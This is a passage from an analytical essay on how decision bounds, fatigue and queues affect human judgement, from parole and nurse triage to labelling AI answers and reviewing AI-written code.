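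Rewarding speed also did not make people less demanding about their answers. When participants could earn a bonus for submitting more than four correct analogies per minute, they took 11 seconds per question instead of 14, but their accuracy and confidence hardly changed, so they must have saved the time without accepting worse answers. Other participants started with the full bonus and lost part of it with every error, so the best policy was to opt out of every question immediately. Only one of 63 did, which suggests that people had reasons other than money to answer the questions.

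### Whether slow problems are simply harder

A person can have low confidence after a long attempt without having lowered her criterion. Problems that take longer are usually harder, and she may never have become confident about them. Suppose she always wants to be 80% confident, but her patience varies from problem to problem, and when it runs out she submits whatever she has. She is 80% confident in nearly all her quick answers. Of her slow answers, half are at 80% and half are guesses at 20%. Her average confidence therefore falls from about 80% on quick answers to 50% on slow ones, with the same criterion throughout.

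The individual ratings could distinguish this from a falling criterion, which averages can't do. If her criterion had fallen to 50%, the ratings for most of her slow answers would be at or slightly above that. In the example, they are all either 80% or 20%.

The "don't know" option partly addresses the problem, because people who have run out of patience can use it instead of guessing. In the 2014 data, participants used it for about a quarter of the word puzzles, and confidence in the submitted answers still fell with time. The analogies are a stricter test, because an error lost as much as a correct answer earned. Anyone less than 50% confident could therefore expect to lose by submitting, yet confidence in submitted answers fell with time there too.

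Ratings made during the work provide evidence that final confidence can't. A person who suddenly thinks of "apple" may jump from 10% confidence to 95%. Her final rating then shows only that her criterion was no higher than 95%, so high confidence in quick answers is weak evidence of a high criterion early on. An early rating is more useful if she could have submitted an answer then and chose not to.

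It isn't clear that she could have, because she may not have had an answer to submit. The first scale appeared after three seconds, and its lowest point was "I still have no idea". Someone who chose 33% may have been expressing hope of finding a solution rather than confidence in one she had already found. The 33% is also an average over different people and problems, so it may combine many ratings near zero with a few high ones. The statistical comparison of first and final confidence uses only the 26 of 44 participants who gave first ratings in all four quarters of their problems. Repeated questions about confidence could have changed how people worked, but Ackerman found very similar results in an earlier group who had solved the puzzles without being asked.

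The 2026 experiments do not resolve these doubts, because participants rated their confidence only after answering, but they do offer a clue. On the analogies, people took longer over the answers they opted out of than over those they submitted, so slow questions were probably the hard ones. When people opted out of the knowledge questions by answering "I don't know", they did so faster than they submitted answers, perhaps because they quickly recognized questions they knew nothing about. If a person's criterion fell simply because time was passing, it should have fallen on the knowledge questions too. Confidence fell only where slow questions also seemed to be harder, as one would expect if difficulty caused much of the pattern. People may instead use a different stopping rule for each kind of task, as Ackerman suggests.

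If people do lower their criterion, they may do so because a minute without progress gives them good reason to expect little further progress, rather than because they are impatient. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would also have to ask people how much they expected another 15 seconds to help.

### Confidence and evidence

Even a real fall in the confidence criterion does not imply a falling bound. The same total of evidence can justify less confidence after a longer wait, as the earlier toss-up example showed. Someone with a constant bound could therefore seem to become less demanding if researchers looked only at her confidence.

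The opposite happens in the card task, where the person who opens cards until she is certain has a constant confidence criterion but a bound that falls from a lead of 13 to a lead of 1. To convert between confidence and the bound, a researcher has to know how the items vary in difficulty and how much evidence is still to come. It isn't obvious what a unit of evidence would be in a word puzzle, so nobody can yet say whether Ackerman's participants lowered a bound in the sense used in moving-dot tasks.

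Reported confidence can also change after the person has stopped. In the three experiments in *Post choice information integration* (2015), changing what people could see after they chose affected how well their confidence distinguished correct choices from errors. Participants in Ackerman's experiments gave their final rating after entering an answer, so they could notice a mistake in it. If slow answers contain more mistakes, people would lower their ratings of those answers more often. Part of the apparent fall in the criterion could then come from doubts that arose only after the decision.

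## Tired judges and waiting queues

Someone who judges many items in a row may change from one item to the next as well as within each one. By late afternoon, she may start every item with a lower bound, or get less out of the same material because she is tired. She may also hurry because other items are waiting. Any of these changes can make her judgements worse, and so can a bound that falls within each item, so a drop in overall accuracy doesn't reveal the cause. But the four causes predict different patterns:

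| Cause | Judgements affected | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound falls within each item | Slow ones, at any hour | Fewer very slow judgements | Lower for slow judgements than for fast ones |
| Starting bound drops during the session | Later ones | Faster | Lower |
| Tiredness lowers the drift rate | Later ones | Slower | Lower |
| Response to the queue | Those made while the backlog is long, however many hours she has worked | Usually faster | Usually lower |

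The two middle rows follow from the accuracy and time formulas given earlier. Suppose a person has a drift rate of 1, with s = 1 and time in minutes. If she lowers her fixed bound from 1.5 to 1 in the afternoon, her accuracy drops from 95% to 88% and her average time from 1.36 to 0.76 minutes. If she keeps her bound at 1.5 but her drift rate falls to 0.5, her accuracy drops to 82% and her average time rises to 1.91 minutes.

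A long queue could change the model's parameters by leading a judge to start with a lower decision bound, to lower the bound faster during each item, or both. To separate the queue's effect from that of tiredness, a researcher needs busy periods early in the session and quiet ones late in it. If the backlog always grows during the day, hours worked and queue length will predict the same changes.

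Analyzing a whole session together can also make a constant bound appear to fall, or hide a real fall. Suppose half of this person's judgements come from the morning, when her drift rate is 1, and half from the afternoon, when it is 0.5. Her bound is 1.5 throughout. Accuracy doesn't depend on decision time in either half, but over the whole day it drops from 90% for the quickest judgements to 86% for those that take four minutes, because more of the slow ones come from the afternoon. If she had lowered her starting bound at midday instead, the quick judgements would come mostly from the afternoon and be less accurate than the slow ones, which could hide a real fall in the bound within each item. Researchers should analyze different parts of a session separately before drawing conclusions about single decisions.

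### What sleep loss changes

Diffusion-model studies of sleep loss have most consistently found a lower drift rate. *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* reports a drop only on its most demanding task, in line with earlier studies. Three hours of recovery sleep did not bring the drift rate back up. The paper describes the drift rate as the parameter that seems most sensitive to both sleep deprivation and recovery.

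Some studies suggest that people raise their decision bounds after going without sleep, and that the bounds return to normal after recovery. Others found lower bounds, as did this study on its most demanding task after the short recovery night.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that the best response to a lower drift rate depends on the task. The best bound is highest for items of medium difficulty, so a person should raise her bound if tiredness makes a very easy task moderately hard, and lower it if tiredness makes a moderately hard task very hard. This could explain a change in either direction without assuming that tired people have become careless, although some may have.

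Researchers who measure only average speed could miss a large effect of tiredness. Suppose a person starts with a drift rate of 1 and a bound of 1, so she is correct 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. If her drift rate then halves and she lowers her bound to 0.9, she still takes 0.76 seconds but is correct only 71% of the time. Her average time stays the same because the lower bound offsets the delay from weaker evidence.

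Sleep loss is also an imperfect guide to the effects of a long session. A person who has been awake all night is tired from the first item, whereas someone who slept well may become tired or bored only after hours of similar work. The sleep studies make it plausible that a long session lowers the drift rate, but they don't show how many hours of judging that would take.

### Parole decisions and decision fatigue

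Most field research on long sessions studies decision fatigue. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones builds up. In the best-known example, a 2011 study by Danziger and colleagues of parole decisions in Israel, judges were much more likely to grant parole to prisoners they saw in the morning or just after a food break. The researchers argued that the order of cases was plausibly random, and that after a run of hard decisions, judges tended to keep things as they were by refusing parole.

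*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics mainly argued the study overestimated the effect. A later replication attempt, unpublished at the time, also pointed to a weaker effect. Other studies of judges have found evidence both for and against decision fatigue.

The order of cases is a concern in many studies of this kind, because whoever sets the schedule may know something about the cases that the researchers don't. If weak applications tend to come late in a session, judges will refuse more applications then even if they aren't tired. Time management could have a similar effect. Suppose refusals take less time than grants, and a judge with only a few minutes left before lunch takes another case only if it looks short. The last cases before lunch will then be mostly refusals, even if she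 judges each one as she would have earlier in the day.

Even a real effect of fatigue would not show that judges had lowered their bounds. Suppose a judge starts each case leaning slightly towards refusal, with her total at -0.5. She grants parole if it reaches the upper bound and refuses if it reaches the lower one. For a prisoner who deserves parole, three versions of the judge compare as follows:

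| | Drift rate | Bound | Wrong refusals | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 1 | 1.5 | 13% | 1.6 min |
| Lower bound | 1 | 1 | 36% | 0.8 min |
| Poorer evidence | 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% | 2.0 min |

Lowering the bound gives the initial leaning more influence because less evidence accumulates before the decision. A lower drift rate has almost the same effect on refusals because the evidence against the leaning is weaker. A researcher who knows only how many prisoners received parole can't distinguish these explanations. Deliberation times could help if they exclude time spent on formalities.

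In medicine, researchers have attributed several different changes to decision fatigue. Doctors prescribed antibiotics and opioids more often later in the day, and surgeons at one orthopedic clinic scheduled operations for about 40% of patients at the start of a half-day shift but about 20% by the end. Tired doctors may prescribe an antibiotic because it satisfies the patient and ends the appointment quickly, and tired surgeons may decide not to operate because that feels safe. Andersson and colleagues object that researchers rarely know in advance which direction fatigue should push a decision, and can easily explain either direction afterwards.

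### The Swedish nurse line

Andersson and colleagues addressed this problem by registering their hypotheses and analysis plan before they had access to the data. They used records of 231,076 calls to 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. For each call, the nurse rates how urgently the patient needs in-person care, on a five-level scale from waiting to immediate attention.

They treated fatigue as an increase in the cost of information. A tired nurse should gather less of it and rely more on her expectations, so she should more often choose her personal default, the rating she usually gives for that type of complaint. She should also give higher ratings overall, since sending a patient to be seen is safer than ruling out a serious condition without asking more questions. In the diffusion model, a higher cost of information usually lowers the best starting bound, so the study comes close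 to testing whether the bound drops during a shift.

The main comparison used overlapping shifts. Between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m., some nurses were near the end of a morning shift and others had just started an afternoon one. The morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and four calls for the afternoon nurses. Both groups received calls from the same pool in a nearly random order, so differences in the callers were unlikely to explain differences in the ratings.

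The tired nurses rated calls 0.07 points more urgent, and their odds of choosing their personal default were 7% higher. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. In a second comparison, of intense runs of calls before and after breaks, the estimated effects were small and opposite to the prediction. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one.

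An earlier study, *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), tested whether nurses on a Scottish helpline made more cautious referrals as the time since their last break increased, using about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that previous research on telephone assessment found such a shift, but they don't explain why their result differs. In their own data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at 6 p.m. and 21.1% at midnight. People probably call about different problems in the evening, when their local clinics are closed, so this rise could easily be mistaken for a steady effect of tiredness.

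The result is strong evidence against a large change in these ratings over an ordinary shift, but weaker evidence that the nurses judged equally well throughout. The study did not measure whether ratings were correct, so errors in opposite directions could have canceled out in the average. The main tests also used fewer than 10,000 calls each, because only a small part of the data met the conditions for a fair comparison. Software guided the nurses' questions, which may have reduced some effects of tiredness.

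Call length gives a rough check on whether the nurses stopped earlier. The researchers did not predict how tiredness would affect it, because a tired nurse might ask fewer questions or need longer for each one. During the overlap, the nurses who had worked longest had slightly shorter calls, but calls just before a break were slightly longer than those just after it. Both differences were around 17 seconds, in calls that averaged 7.6 minutes. If the nurses were lowering their bounds as they tired, something else must have kept the calls almost as long.

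### How long to keep testing while others wait

A queue gives a person a reason to lower her bound even if she is not tired. *Diagnostic Accuracy in Congested Environments* uses the example of a triage nurse who orders tests to find out whether a patient's condition is serious. Each test improves the diagnosis but makes everyone else wait longer. The opportunity cost of another test therefore includes the delay to other people, and it grows with the number waiting.

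Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, worked out the best policy for a provider who diagnoses customers while others wait. Customers arrive over time, and each belongs to one of two types. The provider runs imperfect tests one after another and updates her belief about the customer's type after each result. She should keep testing while her belief lies within a certain interval, and stop once she is sure enough of either type. The interval gets narrower as congestion grows, so she should accept less certainty when more people are waiting.

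A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that serious and minor conditions are equally common, each test points to the correct one 70% of the time, and a correct diagnosis is worth 1. Delaying one person by the length of a test costs 0.01, and each test delays the current patient as well as everyone in the queue. If the number of people stays constant, the best policy is to stop when one diagnosis leads by the following number of test results:

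| People delayed, including the patient | Cost of one test | Required lead | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 3 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 70% |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0 (no tests) | 50% |

With 25 people waiting, even the first test is not worthwhile, because it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by 0.20 but carries a penalty of 0.25. Even an alert and careful nurse would do best by guessing. The example leaves out patients who arrive later, whom a long test also delays, so the actual penalty would be higher.

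The queue can also make the best bound fall during a single diagnosis. New patients arrive while the nurse works on the current one, so the backlog may be longer after the fifth test than after the first. If it grows from four people to ten, her required lead in the table drops from two to one. Alizamir and colleagues find that, under some additional conditions, the interval should also shrink as more tests are completed. A response to the queue can therefore look like a bound that falls with time spent on the item, unless the researcher knows how many people were waiting at each moment.

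If nobody is waiting, the provider should stop testing at the same levels of certainty whether 50% or 90% of customers belong to one type. But when there is a queue, she should stop at lower levels of certainty if a customer's type is harder to guess in advance. A plausible reason is that the people waiting will then need more tests too, which makes the provider's time more valuable.

Sometimes the nurse should choose a diagnosis that contradicts the test results. If 80% of patients have a serious condition and one test points to a minor one, the chance of a serious condition is still 63%. The nurse might order more tests if no one else is waiting, but when the queue is long, it may be best to treat the condition as serious and call the next patient. This resembles the earlier result that a person who has waited a long time should sometimes choose the option she originally expected, but here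 the reason is the queue rather than doubts about the evidence.

*Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* reports that participants in a laboratory test of this kind of model didn't respond strongly enough to congestion. They stopped too early when few customers were waiting and gathering more information would have added relatively little to congestion costs. When congestion increased, they were too slow to make a diagnosis without testing or before a test result arrived. Their diagnoses were less accurate and their congestion costs higher than under the best policy. In the example above, someone who always required a lead of two would make both mistakes, stopping too soon with two people and testing too much with ten.

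These participants would have done better if they had lowered their bounds more when the queue was long. The experiment shows that people can be too careful given how many are waiting, although most concern about queues is that they make people careless. It also supports treating the queue as a separate influence on the bound, since researchers controlled the congestion and participants partly responded to it.

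### Crowded hospitals

Hospital records show that people work faster when more patients need them. KC and Terwiesch (2009), in *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety*, studied heart and chest surgery patients and the staff who move patients around a hospital. A 10% increase in load shortened the surgery patients' stays by two days, and a 20% increase cut the transport staff's time per trip by 30 seconds.

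The speed-up did not last under overwork, KC and Terwiesch's term for long periods of high load. A 1% increase in overwork lengthened surgery patients' stays by six hours. At that rate, a 10% increase would add two and a half days, which is more than a 10% increase in load shortened stays. A 10% increase in overwork was also associated with a 2% higher likelihood of death. Higher load was associated with earlier discharges, which were associated with a small increase in deaths.

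The contrast between load and overwork loosely resembles the difference between responding to a queue and becoming tired. People work faster under current pressure, but accumulated work slows them down and makes the results worse. However, moving a patient requires little weighing of evidence, so the transport staff must have sped up in some way other than lowering a decision bound. The length of surgery patients' stays depends on recovery, available beds and complications as well as on when a doctor feels sure enough to discharge them.

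Crowding doesn't always make care faster. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* used two years of data from 203 California hospitals and found that patients stayed longer as occupancy rose, until the hospital reached a tipping point. Beyond that point, hospitals discharged patients early to make room. *Doctors Under Load* (Batt and Terwiesch, 2012) found that crowding in one emergency department slowed common steps such as collecting laboratory samples and placing a patient's first order. Doctors and nurses also changed how they treated patients in order to work faster. A patient's total time in the department combines these opposing effects, so it doesn't measure how long a doctor deliberated.

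When samples arrive more slowly, a doctor may also have less evidence to use. If she always decides after an hour, even without the test results, her decisions will get worse in a crowded department. If she waits for the results, her decisions may stay as accurate but take longer. Lower accuracy under crowding could therefore come from poorer evidence, a lower bound or both.

### Two kinds of error

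In *Gatekeeping under Congestion*, Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2017) used seven years of records from a large British teaching hospital to estimate separately how often emergency doctors admitted people who didn't need a hospital bed and how often they sent home people who did. The researchers counted an admission as avoidable if the patient left within 24 hours with no recorded treatment or procedure, and a discharge as wrongful if the patient came back within seven days and was then admitted.

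When congestion rose by one standard deviation, the rate of avoidable admissions rose by 7.7% and the rate of wrongful discharges fell by 3.3%, though the fall was significant only at the 10% level. Doctors seem to have required less evidence for admission but not for discharge, probably because sending home someone who is seriously ill is the worse mistake. If they had required less evidence for both decisions, or had kept the same standards but worked with poorer evidence, both kinds of error should have increased.

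In the diffusion model, this corresponds to lowering only the bound for admission. But doctors could also have had poorer evidence and shifted towards admission to compensate, which is closer to how Freeman and colleagues interpret their results. They argue that congestion makes a serious error at discharge more likely, so doctors admit more patients to guard against it. Both explanations predict more avoidable admissions without more wrongful discharges, so even this study's separate estimates of the two errors can't show how much of the change came from the bound.

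Few field studies can separate a lower decision bound from poorer evidence. Researchers would need to know how long each person deliberated, what information she had at the time, whether she was right, how long the queue was and how many hours she had worked. Hospital records usually give total times, which include waiting for rooms and results, and they often show the correct decision only indirectly. The avoidable-admission measure, for instance, could count a sensible overnight stay for observation as an error.

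The effect also depends on which part of the service is crowded. Freeman and colleagues contrast their finding with studies of intensive care units, where staff refused admissions and discharged patients early when their own unit was full. Emergency doctors instead sent more patients to the rest of the hospital when they were busy. In *Gatekeepers at Work* (2017), Freeman, Savva and Scholtes studied a similar choice in a maternity unit, where midwives referred more complex cases to specialists at a higher rate under congestion. Sending patients to someone else was the quickest safe way to finish with them in both the emergency department and the maternity unit.

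The emergency department could also send uncertain cases to a unit where patients could stay for up to 24 hours under a senior emergency doctor. Doctors in the main department were working towards a four-hour target. After adjusting for differences between the unit's patients and others, the researchers estimated that the unit prevented 93 avoidable admissions and 12 wrongful discharges for every 1,000 patients it took. A fresh doctor with more time could reduce errors whether the first doctor had lowered her bound or lacked good evidence. The researchers also estimated that moving the unit's staff and beds back into the main department would have reduced errors by less.

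## Judging long AI answers

No published study appears to have tested whether people who judge AI answers lower their decision bounds as they read. Researchers have measured how long judges take, which parts of an answer they read and how often they agree. So far, researchers can only infer from the diffusion model how a falling bound would affect judges' verdicts.

### Slow labels and tired labels

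Suppose one of two answers is better, and evidence for it builds at a drift rate of 0.5, with s = 1 and time in minutes. These values are invented. The table shows the chance that a judge's label (her recorded verdict) is correct.

| Time taken | Fixed bound of 1.5 | Bound of 1.5/(1 + 0.25t) | Tired judge, fixed bound of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 min | 82% | 82% | 73% |
| 2 min | 82% | 73% | 73% |
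| 4 min | 82% | 68% | 73% |
| 8 min | 82% | 62% | 73% |

If the judge's bound falls, her slower labels are less accurate. She gets 38% of the eight-minute ones wrong, compared with 18% of the quickest. But even with the bound fixed at 1.5, only about a third of judgements last more than two minutes and fewer than 1% last more than eight, and a falling bound ends them sooner. Most of her labels are therefore at least as accurate as the tired judge's.

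Fatigue lowers the accuracy of all the tired judge's labels equally, so her slow labels are as reliable as her quick ones. She also averages 0.9 minutes per label instead of 1.9, so she produces about twice as many per hour. A developer who discards every label that took more than four minutes would remove the worst work of a judge whose bound falls, but would remove labels from the tired judge that are as good as the ones that remain.

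Padding answers also makes a judge less accurate if her bound falls over time. Suppose a system doubles the length of its answers without adding anything that helps her. She now takes in evidence half as fast, so the drift rate v and the noise variance s² both halve. Their ratio v/s² stays the same, so with a fixed bound she would be just as accurate as before but take twice as long. With a falling bound, a verdict she would have reached after two minutes, at a bound of 1, now comes after four, at a bound of 0.75, and her accuracy drops from 73% to 68%.

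Developers often use such labels to train a reward model, which learns to score answers. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the share of labels that favor an answer into a difference in score. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note that the diffusion model gives the same formula when one ignores response times. With s = 1, the difference in score is 2va. For the pair above, it is 1.5 with labels from the judge with the fixed bound of 1.5 and 1 with labels from the tired judge. Labels from tired judges would therefore shrink every difference by a third but leave the answers in the same order.

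A falling bound shrinks the differences in quality that the reward model learns, and it shrinks small differences the most. Judges take longest on close pairs, so they decide them with the lowest bounds. A subtle mistake in an otherwise good answer could therefore have much less effect on the score.

When testers use the labels to compare two systems, random errors make the systems look more alike. If one system gives the better answer in 70% of pairs, it wins 63% of comparisons when labels are 82% correct, 59% when they are 73% correct and 55% when they are 62% correct. Showing that it is better takes about twice as many comparisons with 73% correct labels as with 82%, and about seven times as many with 62%. More comparisons don't help if the errors favor one system, which can happen when it tends to make its mistakes in a part of the answer that judges don't reach.

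### Errors near the start and near the end

In a written answer, one false claim can outweigh everything else, so it matters when the judge reads it. Suppose she needs eight minutes to read two answers in full. Answer A is better written and gains 0.25 of net evidence per minute, but it contains one serious error, worth -3. For simplicity, we ignore noise and assume she recognizes the error as soon as she reads it. After eight minutes, A's total is 2 - 3 = -1, so she should choose B.

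A judge with a fixed bound of 1.5 commits to A after six minutes if she hasn't yet reached the error. With the falling bound from the table, she commits after 3.3 minutes, when the bound has dropped to 0.82. In either case, she will miss an error that comes after she commits.

In the urgency-gating model, she could miss an early error instead. Suppose evidence fades with a time constant of two minutes, and her urgency grows so slowly that she commits only when she finishes reading. By then, an error from the first minute has 3% of its original weight, while an error from the seventh has 61%. Her remaining evidence favors A by 0.40 if the error came in the first minute, and B by 1.33 if it came in the seventh.

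| | Error at 1 min | Error at 5 min | Error at 7 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound, no leak | Chooses B | Chooses B | Commits to A too soon |
| Falling bound, no leak | Chooses B | Commits to A too soon | Commits to A too soon |
| Fast leak, commits at 8 min | Chooses A | Narrowly chooses B | Chooses B |

Missing early errors would therefore suggest leak, and missing late ones would suggest early commitment. A judge with a fixed bound could miss late errors too, since a bound of 0.82 would also lead to stopping after 3.3 minutes. Padding the answers to twice their length could distinguish this judge from one whose bound falls. The judge with the low fixed bound would still stop about 41% of the way through, while the judge whose bound falls would stop after 5.2 of the 16 minutes, or about 33% of the way through.

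The two-minute time constant is a guess. The laboratory estimates of about a quarter of a second come from flickering grids and moving dots, but a judge can remember that answer A contains a mistake long after she has forgotten its wording. She can also reread the text, which stays on the screen. Leak seems more likely to affect minor flaws she notices in passing than an error she has consciously identified. An error in the first line of the second answer comes about halfway through the reading, so researchers need to know when she read it as well as where it was.

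de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded this kind of detail. They blurred pairs of AI answers so that judges had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The 300 judges compared ten pairs each, and three people judged every pair. They rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the answer they rejected.

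We would expect this if judges commit before they finish reading. But the researchers planted no errors, so we don't know what the judges missed, and the ends of answers may have been less informative. Judges who disagreed had read about as much of the text (57%) as those who agreed (58%). The researchers also left out the longest tenth of the items, and the average pair was only 272 words long, not counting the prompt.

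Judges who disagreed read more slowly than those who agreed (338 versus 315 milliseconds per word) and were more likely to go back and forth between the answers. A falling decision bound could explain both results, but so could hard pairs, which also divide people more.

Simply returning to a section, however, was more common among judges who agreed. Judges returned to a section in 54% of trials, and 74% of those who did so last revisited the answer they then chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that they were checking it before submitting. If so, part of the recorded time came after the judge had decided, and counting it as deliberation would put the bound at the wrong point in time.

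### How long judges take and how often they agree

The time per item varies widely between tasks. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 people each judged about 90 items of AI feedback on stories, taking a median of 82 seconds per item. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), comparing two outputs took a median of 1.92 minutes, and scoring with a rubric (a list of separate criteria) took 4.73 minutes.

Judges also differ greatly in speed on the same task. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of AI stories of about 500 words. The fastest student took a median of 108 seconds per pair and the slowest took 418. An earlier version of the paper gives an overall median of 5.2 minutes. Pooling these judgements would mostly compare slow people with fast people, so researchers need to compare each judge's slow verdicts with the same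 judge's quick ones.

The students kept a steady pace, which the researchers take as a sign that they stayed engaged. Four reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their judgements and two said it might have. A steady pace is weak evidence against tiredness, however, because tired readers can maintain their pace by lowering their decision bound. Accuracy would settle the matter, but these stories had no correct ranking. On average, two students agreed on their overall preference for 52% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences in what readers value, since individual students were fairly consistent in the qualities they rewarded.

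Other judges do speed up. The three people who labelled tweet sentiment for *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) took about 20 seconds per tweet in the training batch and less than 9 by the sixth batch. As the work went on, they also gave consecutive tweets the same label more often. Practice, which raises the drift rate, or a lower starting bound could explain the speed. Practice should also make people more accurate, while a lower bound should make them less accurate. The researchers found no link between speed and agreement, which doesn't fit either explanation on its own, although the two effects could cancel out. Labelling a tweet is also much simpler than comparing long answers.

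Agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy because judges can share a bias. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which compares answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer even when they were no better on measures critical to safety. In a more direct test in *JudgmentBench*, returning judges compared 300 pairs after the researchers had regenerated the worse output so that the other became the longer one. About two thirds of the judges' original above-chance preference for better outputs seemed to be associated with length. The researchers caution that length and quality may be related, so this need not be bias.

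As in the parole example, a leaning towards longer answers would influence a judge's choices more if she lowered her bound or her drift rate dropped. If judges increasingly preferred longer answers late in a session, that would suggest one of these had happened, but it wouldn't show which.

### Response times in preference learning

Some researchers want to use judges' response times to train AI systems, reasoning that a quick choice signals a strong preference. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ResponseRank* with MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 comparisons with four judgements each. To allow for differences in reading speed, they only compared times from the same judge on texts of similar length. The resulting reward model predicted 72.4% of held-out preferences, barely more than a version with random rankings (72.2%).

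Deliberation time could still be informative despite this result. The recorded time also included further ratings and written justifications, so a judge with a strong opinion might have taken longer because she had more to write.

Echenique and colleagues assume that judges differ in their preferences but share one fixed bound. They prove that response times then make it possible to recover the average preference, even if each judge makes only one choice. Their method worked on simulated data and on choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. They say that standard datasets for training AI systems don't yet include response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also assumes fixed bounds.

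If judges' decision bounds do fall over time, these methods will give misleading results for slow choices. Echenique and colleagues estimate the bound mainly from the fastest responses, so their estimate would be close to its starting height, and they would then apply it to judgements made when the bound was much lower. A slow label might be nearly a guess but would look like a careful judgement between two similar answers. Reading time is another problem, because even the fastest judge of a long answer spends most of the recorded time reading.

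### Reviewers with a growing queue

The best evidence on queues of AI output comes from software companies, where developers submit code changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before they are merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were writing an average of 44.3 pull requests a month each, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

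The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped mostly by sending work around its human reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
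| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Yet the share of pull requests that the company merged stayed nearly flat, and so did the share that reversed earlier changes. These figures alone don't prove that the lost reviews were unimportant.

The merge rate can't support that conclusion, because it depends on both the quality of the changes and the strictness of the reviewers. Suppose 10% of changes are defective, and reviewers catch 80% of these and wrongly reject 2% of the sound ones. They merge 90% of all changes. If the defective share doubles to 20% and reviewers catch only 40% of the defective changes, they still merge 90%, but the share of merged changes that are defective rises from 2% to 13%.

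Reversals come closer to measuring quality, but a team reverses a change only if somebody notices the defect, and it may fix the defect with a new change instead. He and colleagues therefore checked whether developers opened more bug fixes soon after merging changes written with AI. The developers did, but they also opened more new features, and the difference between the two increases was negligible. The researchers couldn't tell whether a fix involved the same files as the earlier change. They read the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but noted that all these measures could miss defects, outages and harder maintenance.

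The flat rates are equally consistent with benign explanations. The changes may have been sound enough to need less review, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. People did look at a smaller share of the changes. How closely they examined the ones they did review is unknown, because a reviewer can approve a change without comment whether they read every line or none.

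In these models, skipping a review means setting the bound at zero before reading anything, like the triage nurse with 25 people waiting, rather than lowering it during the review. He and colleagues found that changes written with AI took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging, but this interval includes waiting, so it doesn't measure how long anyone deliberated.

Other evidence suggests that the company isn't unusual. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said they had more changes than they could review, which can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects, though someone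 may have read them without recording it.

Part of the difference may come from who uses AI rather than how much it produces. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organizations. People typically reviewed pull requests with signs of AI 8.1 percentage points less often than other pull requests, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. The human review rate fell below 30% for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use.

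### How to test for a falling bound

To test judges directly, a researcher needs pairs of answers with a known correct verdict. She could take two equally good answers and add a factual error to one of them, placing it near the start in some copies and near the end in others. To match the errors for difficulty, she could show the passages on their own to a separate group and keep the errors that people spot equally often.

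She would then place these pairs at random positions in ordinary judging sessions, among pairs with no planted error, so that judges wouldn't look for a mistake in every item. A counter on the screen would show either 5 or 50 waiting items, chosen at random, so that a long queue was as common early in a session as late. The software would record which passages were on the screen and when.

The causes would then leave different traces in the errors that judges miss:

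| Cause | Errors that judges miss more often |
|---|---|
| Bound falls within each item | Late ones, at any hour, and more so in padded answers |
| Starting bound drops during the session | Late ones, in the later part of the session |
| Tiredness lowers the drift rate | Early and late ones, in the later part of the session |
| Response to the queue | Late ones, when the counter shows 50 |
| Fast leak | Early ones, in judgements that take a long time |

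A decline in accuracy with time would not be enough to show that a judge lowered her bound. A judge who finds the planted error can answer at once, while one who overlooks it keeps looking and eventually guesses, so slow verdicts would be less accurate even if the bound stayed the same. The test therefore needs padded answers. On some items, the software could also ask for the judge's verdict at a random moment, much as Palestro and colleagues did with moving dots, so that she doesn't choose when to stop.

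Such a study would need about 360 quick and 360 slow judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 82% to 73%, even if all the judgements were independent. It would need more in practice, because judgements by the same person or of the same pair are not independent. Slow judgements are also scarcer than quick ones.

### What each remedy would fix

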